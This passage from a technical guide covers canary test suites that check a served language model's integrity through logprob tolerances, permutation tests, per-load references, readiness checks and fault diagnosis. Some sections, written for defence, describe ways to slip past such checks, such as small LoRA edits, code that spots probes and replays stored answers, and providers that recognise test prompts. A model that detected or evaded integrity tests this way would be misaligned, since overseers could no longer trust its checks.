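For the Qwen model, an uncompressed copy in a different serving program agreed with the reference less often than a copy with a compressed cache, so no threshold on this score could accept the uncompressed copy and reject the compressed one. In the last row, a model quantized to 4-bit weights still picks the expected token more than nine times out of ten, so a probe that compares one token of ordinary text would usually fail to detect the change.

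### A tolerance on logprobs

With a tolerance, a probe passes if its logprobs are within a set distance of the reference. This method requires only one run per probe and suits an operator who can read logprobs and knows which hardware and software the model runs on.

The operator should set the tolerance by measurement. One method is to run each probe once on each of 199 loads known to be good, record how far the logprobs deviate from the reference, and use the largest deviation as the tolerance. If the next load is also good and nothing distinguishes it from the others, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding the tolerance, so the benign mismatch rate is about 0.5% per probe. If the runs never differ, the tolerance is zero and the rule requires an exact match.

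A tolerance of 0.01, as in the "blue" and "bright" example, would be too tight for many models. Qi and colleagues observed a logit change of 0.125, a single bfloat16 step. If two tokens are tied at 50% and the logit of one drops by that amount, its logprob falls by about 0.06.

The right tolerance also differs between tokens. Fu and colleagues found that logits fluctuate by similar amounts whether a token is likely or unlikely. A token's logprob moves by about 1 − *p* times the shift in its logit, where *p* is the token's probability, so an unlikely token has a noisy logprob even though its probability barely changes. If every logprob had the same limit, most benign mismatches would come from tokens the model almost never picks.

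Karvonen and colleagues likewise set their threshold from a calibration set generated on trusted hardware. They tried pooling several acceptable setups into one set, which is convenient but widens the range of results that pass. With the pooled set, their standard score could not reliably detect an increase in the Qwen model's temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. When both sides used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

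They also had to decide which differences to count as benign. The different serving program in the table deviated about as much as the compressed cache, so they left it out of the acceptable range for their main results. They think the user should make this decision, since no statistical method can determine which differences matter.

### A statistical test on repeated samples

A statistical test compares a group of new outputs with a group of recorded ones. It is the right choice when outputs vary from run to run and the tester cannot prevent it. This can happen when a customer queries a busy service, or when the probes are border inputs and the tester can see only text. A statistical test needs more requests than a tolerance check.

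*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simple test of this kind. The prompt is the single letter "x", and the tester requests one output token and the logprobs of the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 20. The tester repeats this *N* times for the reference and *N* times for the new check. If a token appears in some lists but not others, the tester fills in the lowest logprob from each list that lacks it, since the true value cannot be higher.

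The tester then averages each token's logprob over the *N* samples, which gives *a*<sub>i</sub> for the reference and *b*<sub>i</sub> for the new check. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference over all *n* tokens:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> |*a*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>|

If two tokens' averages move from −0.70 to −0.75 and from −1.20 to −1.10, *S* is (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075. A *permutation test* shows whether that is unusually large. The tester mixes all 2*N* samples, splits them at random into two groups of *N*, calculates *S* again, and repeats this many times. The *p*-value is the share of random splits in which *S* is at least as large as the original *S*. If the model has not changed, the original split is like any random split, so the *p*-value is usually not small. A *p*-value below a chosen level, such as 1%, counts as a mismatch.

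The number of samples limits how small the *p*-value can be. Three old and three new samples can be split in only 20 ways, and two of these (the real split and its mirror image) always give the real value of *S*. So however badly damaged the model is, the *p*-value cannot fall below 10%, apart from chance variation in the shuffling. For a false alarm rate of 0.5% per probe, the tester needs at least six samples on each side.

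The shuffling is valid only if old and new samples from an unchanged model are interchangeable. Ten samples from a single load come from the same server within a few seconds, so they vary less than samples from ten different loads. If all the reference samples come from one load, a harmless difference between two servers can look like a significant change. The operator should therefore collect reference samples over many loads. Requiring a minimum value of *S* also makes sense, because with enough samples the test will detect differences too small to matter.

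### How well logprob tracking works

Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, the benchmark used in the B3IT experiments. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, 290 in total. The researchers fine-tuned some versions for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. In others, they set a share of the weights to zero (*pruning*), starting at about 0.1%, or added random noise. During the tests, they mixed the probes with random user requests to reproduce the noise of a busy server. Each test used ten samples per prompt on each side.

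They compared logprob tracking with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and with Model Equality Testing, which compares whole text answers.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two rows is uncertain, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, but logprob tracking costs over 2,000 times less. It also detected smaller changes, reaching an AUC of 0.9 with about 0.1% of the weights pruned, whereas the algebra questions needed about 6% and Model Equality Testing needed 50%. Longer prompts barely helped, with the AUC differing by only about 0.01 between the shortest prompt and one of 33 tokens.

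The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and, judging by the token counts, one sample of each prompt per hour. A customer on this budget needs ten hours to collect the new samples for one test. An operator can collect them in seconds, so the delay does not affect canary tests.

All three methods performed poorly at detecting LoRA updates. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights. In one of the models, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step. Both used the same very low learning rate, but LoRA users typically choose a much higher one, so real LoRA updates may be easier to detect than these results suggest. Even so, someone who wanted to alter a model without failing a canary test could use a small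 LoRA update.

The researchers also monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's samples with those of the day before, and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, all but three of them on models with public weights. No provider confirmed any changes. Two that the researchers had asked about earlier suspected changes declined to give details, and two others did not reply. The number of false alarms is therefore unknown, although the strict rule probably kept it low.

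In one of the suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same but the text of the tokens changed, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer. An operator who stored only the sorted probabilities would have missed this, so the reference should also contain the tokens.

### How many mismatches to allow

The pass rules above give a verdict on each probe. The operator still has to decide how many mismatches the whole suite can have before it fails. Suppose that a suite has 20 probes, each with a benign mismatch rate of 0.5%, and that the operator loads the model 200 times a day. If a single mismatch fails the suite, the chance of a false alarm is

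1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup> = 9.5%

or about 19 false alarms a day. Engineers who see that many would soon start to ignore them. If the suite fails only at two or more mismatches, the chance of exactly one mismatch drops out as well:

1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup> − 20 × 0.005 × 0.995<sup>19</sup> = 0.45%

The same formulas give the chance of detecting a fault if 0.005 is replaced with the probability that the fault changes each answer.

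| Suite fails at | False alarms per load | False alarms at 200 loads a day | Detects a fault that changes each answer with probability 30% | Same, with probability 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mismatch | 9.5% | 19 a day | 99.9% | 64% |
| 2 mismatches | 0.45% | about 1 a day | 99.2% | 26% |
| 3 mismatches | 0.013% | about 1 every five weeks | 96.5% | 7.5% |

Requiring two mismatches instead of one to fail the check barely lowers the chance of detecting a fault that changes 30% of the answers, but it more than halves the chance of detecting a subtle fault. For subtle faults, the better remedy is to choose more sensitive probes.

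The two-mismatch rule can also fail to detect a missing system prompt. Only probe 20 in the previous section's suite checks the system prompt, so if nothing else is wrong, there may be just one mismatch and the suite passes. The operator can avoid this by failing the suite on any mismatch among the twelve readable probes, while allowing one mismatch in total among the eight near-tied probes.

If the readable probes have a benign mismatch rate of 0.01% each, this combination gives a false alarm on 0.19% of loads, or about two every five days. It detects the 30% fault 99.6% of the time, so it improves on the simple two-mismatch rule in both false alarms and detection. However, it is difficult to show that the readable probes are that stable. To be 95% confident that a probe's mismatch rate is below 0.01%, the operator needs about 30,000 runs without a mismatch, which is practical for a short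 question but takes a lot of compute for a 20,000-token document.

All of these figures assume that mismatches are independent, but the probes share a GPU, a driver and a serving program, so a single cause can change several answers at once. Suppose that one load in 200 runs on a server with a slightly different driver, which changes the answers to all 20 probes, and that there are no other benign mismatches. Each probe still has a benign mismatch rate of 0.5%, but the mismatches all occur together. The suite therefore gives a false alarm on 0.5% of loads, or one a day, whether it fails at one mismatch or at ten.

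If a second driver gives different answers, recording a separate reference for it helps, but raising the limit on mismatches does not. The operator should also count false alarms over whole loads, because calculating them from the rates of individual probes assumes that the probes fail independently. The detection figures depend on the same assumption, but a real fault may change most of the answers or none of them.

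### References for each configuration

The operator therefore needs a set of references for every combination of hardware and software in production. The label on each set should include the GPU model and the number of GPUs, the driver and serving software versions, the number format, the kernels, and the order and grouping of the probes. For example, three GPU models, two ways of splitting the weights and two software versions during an upgrade make twelve sets. The readable probes can have the same expected results in every set, so only the near-tied probes need separate recordings.

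Before recording reference answers, the operator checks the hashes of the model files against the approved release to confirm that the answers will come from the right model. The operator then loads the model many times across several servers, runs the suite after each load, and stores the individual logprobs at full precision along with their averages. With the raw values, the operator can change the tolerance later without repeating the runs.

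The operator should also compare a new configuration with an established one, because otherwise the new references will include any fault the configuration already has. The new configuration should pass all the readable probes, and someone should explain any large difference in logprobs before the references are used. If the new configuration deviates as much as a compressed model would, the operator faces the same decision that Karvonen and colleagues faced with the second serving program.

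Anyone who can replace the reference answers can make a tampered model pass. The engineer who changes the serving stack can record new ones, but a second person, ideally from the team that approved the model, should review and sign them. The references should be stored separately from the weights, with different write permissions, so that an intruder who gains access to one cannot automatically change the other.

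The operator records new references after any deliberate change to the weights, tokenizer, prompt template, number format, serving software, driver or hardware. Such changes are best made one at a time. If only the driver has changed and the hashes of the weights still match, a shift in the logprobs most likely comes from the driver. The operator should keep the old references for as long as a return to the old version is possible.

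A failed test is never enough reason to record new references, because recording them from the failing server would make the fault the new standard. Updating references automatically carries a similar risk. Chauvin and colleagues compared each day with the previous one, which works for an outsider looking for sudden changes, but a model that drifted a little every day could pass such a test indefinitely. A canary suite should compare each load with fixed references that someone has approved.

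## Running the tests at each load and acting on a failure

A large service runs many *replicas*, each a complete running copy of the model with its own GPUs and software, and a load balancer distributes user requests among them. Once the references are approved, the operator can require each new replica to pass the canary suite before it receives any requests from users.

### The procedure

1. Hash the model files on the replica's own disk and compare the hashes with the approved ones. Hashing only the central copy would miss damage from the transfer.
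2. Load the weights and start the serving software, with a time limit so that a stuck load counts as a failure. Large models can take 5 to 10 minutes, according to the cloud provider Vultr.
3. Warm up the replica with a few ordinary requests that are not probes. The first requests are slow while the software reserves memory and compiles code. Some software also tries several kernels at this stage and keeps the fastest, which can change the rounding.
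4. Send the canary suite to the replica along the path that user requests take.
5. Compare the answers with the references for this configuration. A missing answer or a missing set of references counts as a failure.
6. If the suite passes, let the load balancer send traffic. If it fails, hold the replica back and leave it running for diagnosis.

The path in step 4 matters because faults can occur before a request reaches the model. Red Hat (2026) describes how the API layer, the software that receives requests and passes them on, can garble tool descriptions or lose part of a conversation. Nothing crashes, but the model receives a prompt in a format it was not trained on and answers less accurately. To detect this, Red Hat proposes running a benchmark through the full stack and comparing the score with the one from direct calls to the model server.

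The operator also has to control which replica answers. Suppose a service has 100 replicas and the load balancer picks one at random for each request. There is about a 40% chance that a new replica would receive none of the suite's 92 requests, and older replicas would answer almost all of them. The operator can send the probes through the ordinary gateway with an instruction that names the replica, so only the last routing decision differs from ordinary traffic.

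Every replica needs its own test run because each has its own copy of the files and its own GPUs, so one can load incorrectly even when the others load correctly. A pass on one server shows only that the approved files and settings can work. Scale AI's smoke test creates a separate endpoint and deletes it afterwards, so it never tests the replicas that serve users.

Testing only at updates also misses the many loads that involve no update, such as when a crashed server restarts or a busy service adds replicas. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends replaying recorded scenarios whenever the model is updated, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls for compatibility tests at the same point.

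### What readiness checks establish

Many services run on Kubernetes, software that starts programs across a group of servers and restarts them after a crash. Kubernetes already sends no requests to a new replica until it passes a *readiness check*, but the usual checks for language models do not examine the model's answers.

llm-d's *vLLM Model-Aware Readiness Probes*, from a project for serving language models on Kubernetes, compares two checks for vLLM. The address `/health` reports success as soon as the server starts, even if the model is still loading. The address `/v1/models` returns an error until the model has loaded and then lists its name. llm-d therefore recommends the second one. Doubleword's *Health Probes* says that vLLM starts its server only after loading the model, in which case `/health` would also be enough, so operators should test their own version. Neither address can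 reveal wrong weights, since a replica with scrambled weights would list the same name.

Other checks send the model a request. Khan (2026), in *Kubernetes Says Ready. Your LLM Still Isn’t*, measured how long a replica took to complete its first answer after Kubernetes declared it ready. The average delay ranged from 3.8 to 14.3 seconds for small models without GPUs. Khan then used a readiness check that sends the word "ping" and waits for the model to finish its reply. NVIDIA's *Observability Architecture* describes an optional "canary" request in the company's serving software, Dynamo. Any successful response within the time limit passes, whatever it contains.

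TensorFlow Extended, a toolkit for machine-learning pipelines, tests a model before releasing it. Its InfraValidator component starts an isolated test server and loads the model there. TensorFlow's *The InfraValidator TFX Pipeline Component* describes two modes: LOAD_ONLY, which stops after loading, and LOAD_AND_QUERY, which also sends sample requests. If validation fails, the pipeline does not release the model.

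InfraValidator tests more than llm-d's check because it can send the model real inputs, but it checks only whether the requests succeed. A separate component evaluates the quality of the predictions. InfraValidator also runs once, before release, and doesn't check that the test environment matches production. llm-d's check runs on every production replica but sends no inputs. A canary suite runs on every production replica, sends inputs and checks the answers.

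The operator can connect the suite to the readiness check. According to *Testing for Reliability*, a chapter of Google's guide to running large services, when this check includes test requests, a faulty update stays paused and no user traffic reaches the new version while engineers find the cause.

llm-d's readiness check runs every 5 seconds and allows 2 seconds for a reply, which is too short for a full suite. A separate program can run the suite once and record the result, and the readiness check can look for a recorded pass. The record has to identify the particular load, or a restarted replica could inherit an old pass. The suite should not be part of the *liveness check*, because Kubernetes restarts a program that fails it. The restart would destroy evidence and could repeat indefinitely.

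### After a failure

The operator first saves the failed answers, then works through the steps below with the replica held back. The quickest step comes first.

| Step | If the suite now passes | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the suite without reloading | A benign mismatch or a brief hardware error is likely | The cause persists, so reload |
| Reload on the same host | Something probably went wrong during the first load or in memory afterwards | The cause survives a reload, so try another host |
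| Load the same files and settings on another host | The first host is the likely cause, for example its GPU, driver or local files | The hosts probably share the cause, so compare hashes and configuration |

Repeating the suite until it passes would defeat its purpose. Suppose a fault makes the suite fail 70% of the time, independently on each run. With no repeats, the faulty replica passes 30% of the time. If the operator allows three attempts and accepts any pass, that rises to 66%. If the operator instead requires two passes in a row after a first failure, it rises only to 36%.

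Finally, the operator compares the deployment with the approved *manifest*, which lists each component and its hash. If a file's hash differs, the operator should stop all new loads of that version, preserve the files, and treat the case as a possible attack until someone finds an innocent explanation. If the hashes match but a setting differs, the operator can restore the setting and run the suite again.

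If everything matches, the next step is to run the suite on a replica that passed earlier and already serves users. If that replica also fails, the likely causes are the references, the test program or a shared component such as the gateway. Sending the probes directly to the model server helps to separate these causes, because a gateway fault won't affect probes that bypass the gateway. If the older replica passes, the fault may be in a loading step that the manifest does not cover.

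The operator can skip steps whose outcome is already clear. If replicas on several hosts fail in the same way, the operator need not try another host. If the model suddenly complies with the phishing request in probe 9, the operator should compare the hashes at once, since reloading could erase evidence of tampering.

### Overrides and records

Holding replicas back reduces capacity, so staff will sometimes want to override a failure. The pressure to do so depends partly on how the operator replaces old replicas. Red Hat's deployment guide describes a rolling update, which needs about twice the usual resources but keeps old replicas running until the new ones are ready, so users stay on the old version if the suite fails. If the operator instead stops the old replicas first, a failed suite leaves users with no service.

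Google recommends that an emergency override of release tests be "noisy", for example by automatically filing a bug report, and that the tests keep running afterwards. For a canary suite, a sensible rule is that the engineer on call can request an override but someone from the team that approved the model must agree. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a security guide for AI, recommends a similar separation of author, reviewer and deployer for the configuration of AI agents. An override should cover one replica and expire within hours. Nobody should be able to override a failed file hash check.

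The log entry for each run should contain:

- the time, host, GPU identifiers and an identifier for the load
- the hash of the manifest and the versions of the suite and references
- the answer, logprobs and verdict for every probe, including those that passed
- any repeats or overrides, with the name of the person responsible and the reason

Logging passing results lets engineers see a gradual shift before it causes a failure. The operator should also attach the load's identifier to every user request, so that they can find the affected answers if they discover a fault later.

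### Faults of the test itself

A suite can pass without testing the model, because some gateways store answers and return them when the same prompt arrives again. A canary probe could then receive an answer that a healthy replica produced last week. The operator can turn off this cache for the suite and confirm that the replica's count of generated tokens rises during the run. The test program can also put a new locker number into the long document each time, so that no stored answer can contain it.

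A special route for test traffic causes a similar problem. Dynamo sends its canary requests through the normal endpoint but marks them as health checks, according to NVIDIA's *Health Check Reference*. Once requests are marked, a later software change could give them a different priority, template or server, even if nobody meant to weaken the test. To detect this, the operator can send a few probes from an ordinary user account and compare the results with those of the marked requests.

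Stale references usually cause false failures, but they can also let an outdated model pass if the model and the references both come from the previous version. The test program should therefore select references by the hash of the approved manifest, not by the model's name.

Staff may also stop taking failures seriously if false alarms are common. Google estimates that engineers would complain vehemently if tests wrongly rejected 1 in 10 of their changes but might not comment on 1 in 100. The earlier calculation gave false alarms on 0.19% of loads, well below 1%, but that figure holds only if the benign mismatch rates are accurate. If the suite almost never fails, staff may forget how to respond. The operator can run a drill every few months by loading a quantised copy on an isolated replica and checking that the suite fails and that someone follows the procedure.

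### Keeping probes secret and changing them

An intruder who knows the probes could train altered weights to still give the expected answers, or add code that returns stored answers when a probe arrives. Engineers can cause the same problem without malice if they adjust a new configuration until the probes pass.

*ServerBench* (2026), which has AI coding agents build serving systems for language models, guards against this. After development ends, the benchmark rebuilds each system from scratch and tests it with sessions drawn from new random seeds. Held-out questions help catch shortcuts that avoid running the model at all. Reviewers also read the code, because behavioural tests can miss prohibited shortcuts.

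The operator of a canary suite can record references for a large secret pool of near-tied inputs and draw some at random for each load. With a pool of 300 and eight draws, an intruder who had learned half the pool would know all eight inputs in about 1 load in 280. The pool needs to be large because an observer could soon learn a small set, such as the ten questions of the sleeper-agent detector described earlier.

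Keeping the probes secret means that every input in the pool needs references for every configuration, and random draws make it harder to compare one load with the next. To keep loads comparable, the operator could fix four near-tied inputs and draw the other four. The readable probes can keep the same task with new names and numbers. An intruder who controls a server can record every probe it receives, so the operator should retire near-tied inputs after a limited number of uses. The operator should also log probes by number and store their text separately. Customers face a related problem when commercial providers recognise test prompts.

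### What a run costs

The estimate below is for the suite of 20 probes, with each near-tied input sent ten times. It assumes that the system prompt and template add 500 tokens to every request, a page of text has 700 tokens, the longest document has 125,000 tokens, and the server reuses no earlier calculations.

| Part of the suite | Requests | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Six border inputs | 60 | 30,000 |
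| Two page-length near-ties | 20 | 24,000 |
| Ten short readable probes | 10 | 6,000 |
| Two long documents | 2 | 146,000 |
| Total | 92 | 206,000 |

If the replica reads 10,000 tokens per second, the input takes about 21 seconds. If the readable probes generate 800 tokens, one after another at 50 per second, they add 16 seconds. The near-tied probes need only a first token, which the model produces as it finishes reading the prompt. The run therefore takes about 37 seconds, adding 6% to 12% to a load of 5 to 10 minutes.

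A fleet of 100 replicas with 200 loads a day would process about 41 million input tokens for these tests. That would take about two hours of one replica's time, or less than 0.1% of the fleet's daily capacity. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) cites a minimum of 16 GPUs per replica for the open model Kimi K2 in one common configuration. With 16 GPUs per replica, the tests would use 33 GPU-hours a day, which costs about $100 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour.

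The delay can matter more than the compute the tests use. Testing would add an hour to upgrading the 100 replicas one at a time, but about six minutes to upgrading them in groups of ten.

An ordinary benchmark would take more computation than the canary tests and detect fewer faults. In an example from OpenVINO's *Testing LLM and VLM serving accuracy*, a model answered 62% of 100 school mathematics questions correctly, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A real drop of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance, and reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 2,400 questions.

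### Repeating the suite between loads

A replica can change after it has passed the tests. Someone may edit the system prompt or update the gateway without reloading the model, and a hardware fault can alter a weight in GPU memory. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes hardware faults that a system's error detection misses and that can look like harmless numerical noise. Its experiments concern training, but *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) studies errors of this kind during inference.

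Repeated runs mainly catch lasting changes. A scheduled test will almost certainly miss an error that affects only a single calculation. A damaged weight stays in memory until the next load, so an hourly test that can detect it limits the exposure to about an hour.

Dynamo sends its canary request only after a worker has had no successful activity for 10 seconds, because ordinary traffic already shows that the worker can respond. This avoids unnecessary availability tests, but a replica that stays busy can return wrong answers without triggering the canary, so an integrity test has to run on busy replicas too.

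An hourly run can be much shorter than the one at loading. Sending only the six border inputs, ten times each, takes about 3 seconds, which adds up to two replica-hours a day across the fleet of 100. With a benign mismatch rate of 0.5% per probe and a limit of one mismatch, the 2,400 daily runs would produce about one false alarm a day. User traffic changes the batches and therefore the rounding, so the operator needs either to record separate references on busy servers or to take the replica out of service briefly for the test.

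Repeating identical probes adds little if the software is deterministic, because probes that miss a fault once will miss it every time. Drawing new inputs from the secret pool gives each run another chance to reveal the fault. If each draw had an independent 20% chance of revealing it, 24 hourly runs would have a 99.5% chance of doing so.

The operator can also check a random sample of real answers. Karvonen and colleagues suggest their recomputation method for such spot checks, which need no matching seed under greedy decoding. They note that small samples are enough to find systematic misconfigurations, because these affect outputs consistently. The sample consists of users' own requests, so a tampered server has no test prompts to detect. However, the operator needs permission to copy those requests to a second machine.

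## Detecting corrupted or misconfigured models

Some loading faults ruin every answer, so almost any probe reveals them. Others break one feature, such as tool calls or long inputs, and leave ordinary conversation intact. The table below lists common faults and, for each one, which of the suite's twenty probes are most likely to fail. These matches are based on how the software works, not on measured detection rates.

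| Fault | Likely symptom | Probes most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or truncated weight file | Loader stops with an error, or the model writes gibberish | Nearly all |
| One weight file from an older version | Fluent answers with shifted probabilities | 1–8 |
| Another model's tokenizer | Gibberish | Nearly all |
| Tokenizer with a few wrong special tokens | Broken tool calls, answers that do not stop | 11, 15 |
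| Wrong prompt template | Ignored instructions, answers that run on | 1–8, 15, 20 |
| Missing or wrong adapter | Wrong style, lost specialist knowledge | 1–8, and a probe of the adapter's own task |
| Fewer bits per weight than approved | Almost normal answers | 1–8 |
| Weights read in the wrong format | Gibberish | Nearly all |
| Context limit too low, wrong position settings | Forgotten or confused parts of long documents | 17, 18 |
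| Defective chip | Occasional wrong tokens, or nothing visible | Any, often none |

Most loaders stop before the canary tests run if a file is missing or incomplete. To support developers who add new layers to a model, some programs instead fill the missing weights with random numbers and print a warning. A complete file from the wrong version is harder to notice. If the two versions are similar, a model with layers from both can still write fluently, and only probes whose top answers are nearly tied are likely to give different results.

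A model receives token numbers rather than text, so another model's tokenizer gives it a different question from the one the user typed. A nearly correct tokenizer is harder to notice. If it has the wrong number for a special token, such as the one that marks the end of an answer or the start of a tool call, plain conversation may still work. A wrong chat template leaves the words intact but changes the markers between the system prompt, the question and the answer, so the model may ignore its instructions or continue past its answer and write the user's next question.

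An *adapter* is a small set of additional weights, often trained with LoRA, that specialises a shared model for one task or customer. A server can hold many adapters, so a wrong name in the configuration can give one customer fluent answers from a model specialised for another. The near-tied probes may miss this error, since small LoRA updates were the hardest changes to detect with logprob tracking. The operator should add a question that only the right adapter answers correctly, and record references for each adapter.

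Faults in the numerical format range from subtle to disastrous. A careful conversion to 4 bits barely changes the text a model generates, but software that confuses the 16-bit format bfloat16 with the older float16 changes almost every weight. For example, the bits that represent 0.0078125 in bfloat16 represent 1 in float16.

A context-length probe catches a fault only if its document is long enough to reach it. If someone sets the limit to 32,000 tokens instead of 128,000, the 20,000-token document in probe 17 still fits, so only probe 18 fails.

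### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made answers from Claude models worse in August and September 2025. All three were in the serving stack rather than in the trained model.

| Fault | Began | Affected | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 | Fix deployed September 4, rollout complete September 16 to 18 |
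| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | Rolled back September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | Rolled back September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

The first fault sent ordinary short requests to servers configured for an upcoming version that accepted a million tokens. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 then misrouted many more. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more because the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were much less affected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004%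 of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

A load-time suite would almost certainly have missed this fault. Each server could pass against the references for its own configuration, and a suite that specifies which replica to test bypasses the faulty routing decision. The increase on August 29 also did not involve loading a model. Probes sent through the gateway without naming a replica could have helped. If each of 92 such requests had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about half of all runs would include at least one misrouted request. But with sticky routing, all 92 might go to the same place. A more dependable test would log which group of servers answered each request and compare it with the group that should have answered.

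The second fault came from a misconfiguration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the text. Some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the replies, and others got obvious syntax errors in code.

A load-time suite had a fair chance of catching this fault, because the fault arrived with a deployment and affected the servers' own output. The exact chance depends on the error rate, which Anthropic did not publish. If one token in 10,000 were wrong and each run of the suite generated 880 tokens, a single replica would produce a wrong token in about 8% of runs. If 100 replicas each ran the suite once, about eight would produce a wrong token. Engineers who looked at each replica separately might repeat the suite, see it pass and dismiss the failure as a benign mismatch.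 Counting failures across the fleet would reveal the pattern.

A pass rule that checks only for the number "144" would accept a reply to probe 12 that also contains a stray Thai word. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process, and a canary suite could apply the same tests to every readable answer.

The history of the third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of 0. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, had switched some operations to 32-bit arithmetic. As a result, different parts of the program could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because a rewrite of the token-selection code seemed to have solved the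 problem.

The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method that is slightly less efficient. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

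Dropping the top token would visibly damage the readable answers, but a suite that always runs in the same small batches on an idle server might never trigger this bug. The operator can make detection more likely by repeating the short probes at several batch sizes, up to the largest used in production. A test of logprobs alone could also pass despite the bug, because the software chooses a token after computing the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the test program should therefore confirm that the chosen token has the highest logprob. Some probes should run without requesting logprobs, in case requesting them changes how the program runs and hides the bug.

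Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to small "canary" groups first. These measures missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Complaints began in early August but at first looked like normal variation. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody connected them with that day's load-balancing change. The incident log on Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company did not confirm until September 12 that Opus 3 was affected.

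The company has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working software from broken software. It said it would run quality evaluations continuously on production systems and build better tools for investigating user complaints. Continuous testing addresses the routing fault, which no test at loading could have ruled out.

### A worked bit flip

Damage can also reach a correctly loaded model when a bit changes in memory. The bfloat16 format stores a number in 16 bits, of which one gives the sign, eight give the exponent *E* and seven give the fraction *F*. For an ordinary positive weight, the value is

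2<sup>*E* − 127</sup> × (1 + *F*/128)

For a weight of 0.0078125, which is 2<sup>−7</sup>, *E* is 120 and *F* is 0.

| | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intact weight | 0 01111000 0000000 | 0.0078125 |
| Lowest fraction bit flipped | 0 01111000 0000001 | 0.0078735 |
| Top exponent bit flipped | 0 11111000 0000000 | 2.7 × 10<sup>36</sup> |

Flipping the lowest fraction bit raises the weight by 1/128, or 0.8%. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to *E* and so multiplies the weight by 2<sup>128</sup>.

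The 0.8% change usually passes a canary suite. Suppose the weight multiplies an input of 1, and the software adds the result to many others for a total between 1 and 2. The flip changes the total by about 0.00006, but neighbouring bfloat16 numbers in that range are 0.0078 apart, so the rounded total stays the same about 127 times out of 128. When it does change, the difference is no larger than an ordinary rounding difference, which the pass threshold has to allow on most servers. Users are unlikely to notice anything either.

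The large flip rarely passes because it affects the rest of the calculation. Many language models rescale the values between layers by dividing them by their root mean square. The square of a value near 10<sup>36</sup> exceeds the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, so the software treats the root mean square as infinite. Dividing by infinity turns the ordinary values into 0. The prompt then no longer affects the result, and the model may repeat one token forever or fail to produce valid numbers.

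A damaged weight, even a huge one, affects the output only when the model uses it, so the probes can miss it. It may belong to a token that appears in none of the probes, or to a part of a mixture-of-experts model that they do not activate. A suite that covers several languages and subjects uses more of the weights, but twenty probes are unlikely to use them all.

### Measured effects of flipped bits

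Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on 13 tasks. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about 5 percentage points on any task, but these averages combine many harmless flips with a few very damaging ones. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini normally scored 84% on a set of yes-or-no questions. When the flip hit the top exponent bit of an intermediate result, the score fell to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Flips in any other position left it above 80%.

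These experiments used float16, which has only five exponent bits. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.0078125 gives 512, a serious error but far smaller than the one in bfloat16. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that bfloat16 was the most vulnerable of the formats they compared and quantised integers were the least. Quantised models can still fail, however. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), random flips in an 8-bit version of the small model OPT-125M occasionally made it collapse, and the researchers traced representative cases to single bits.

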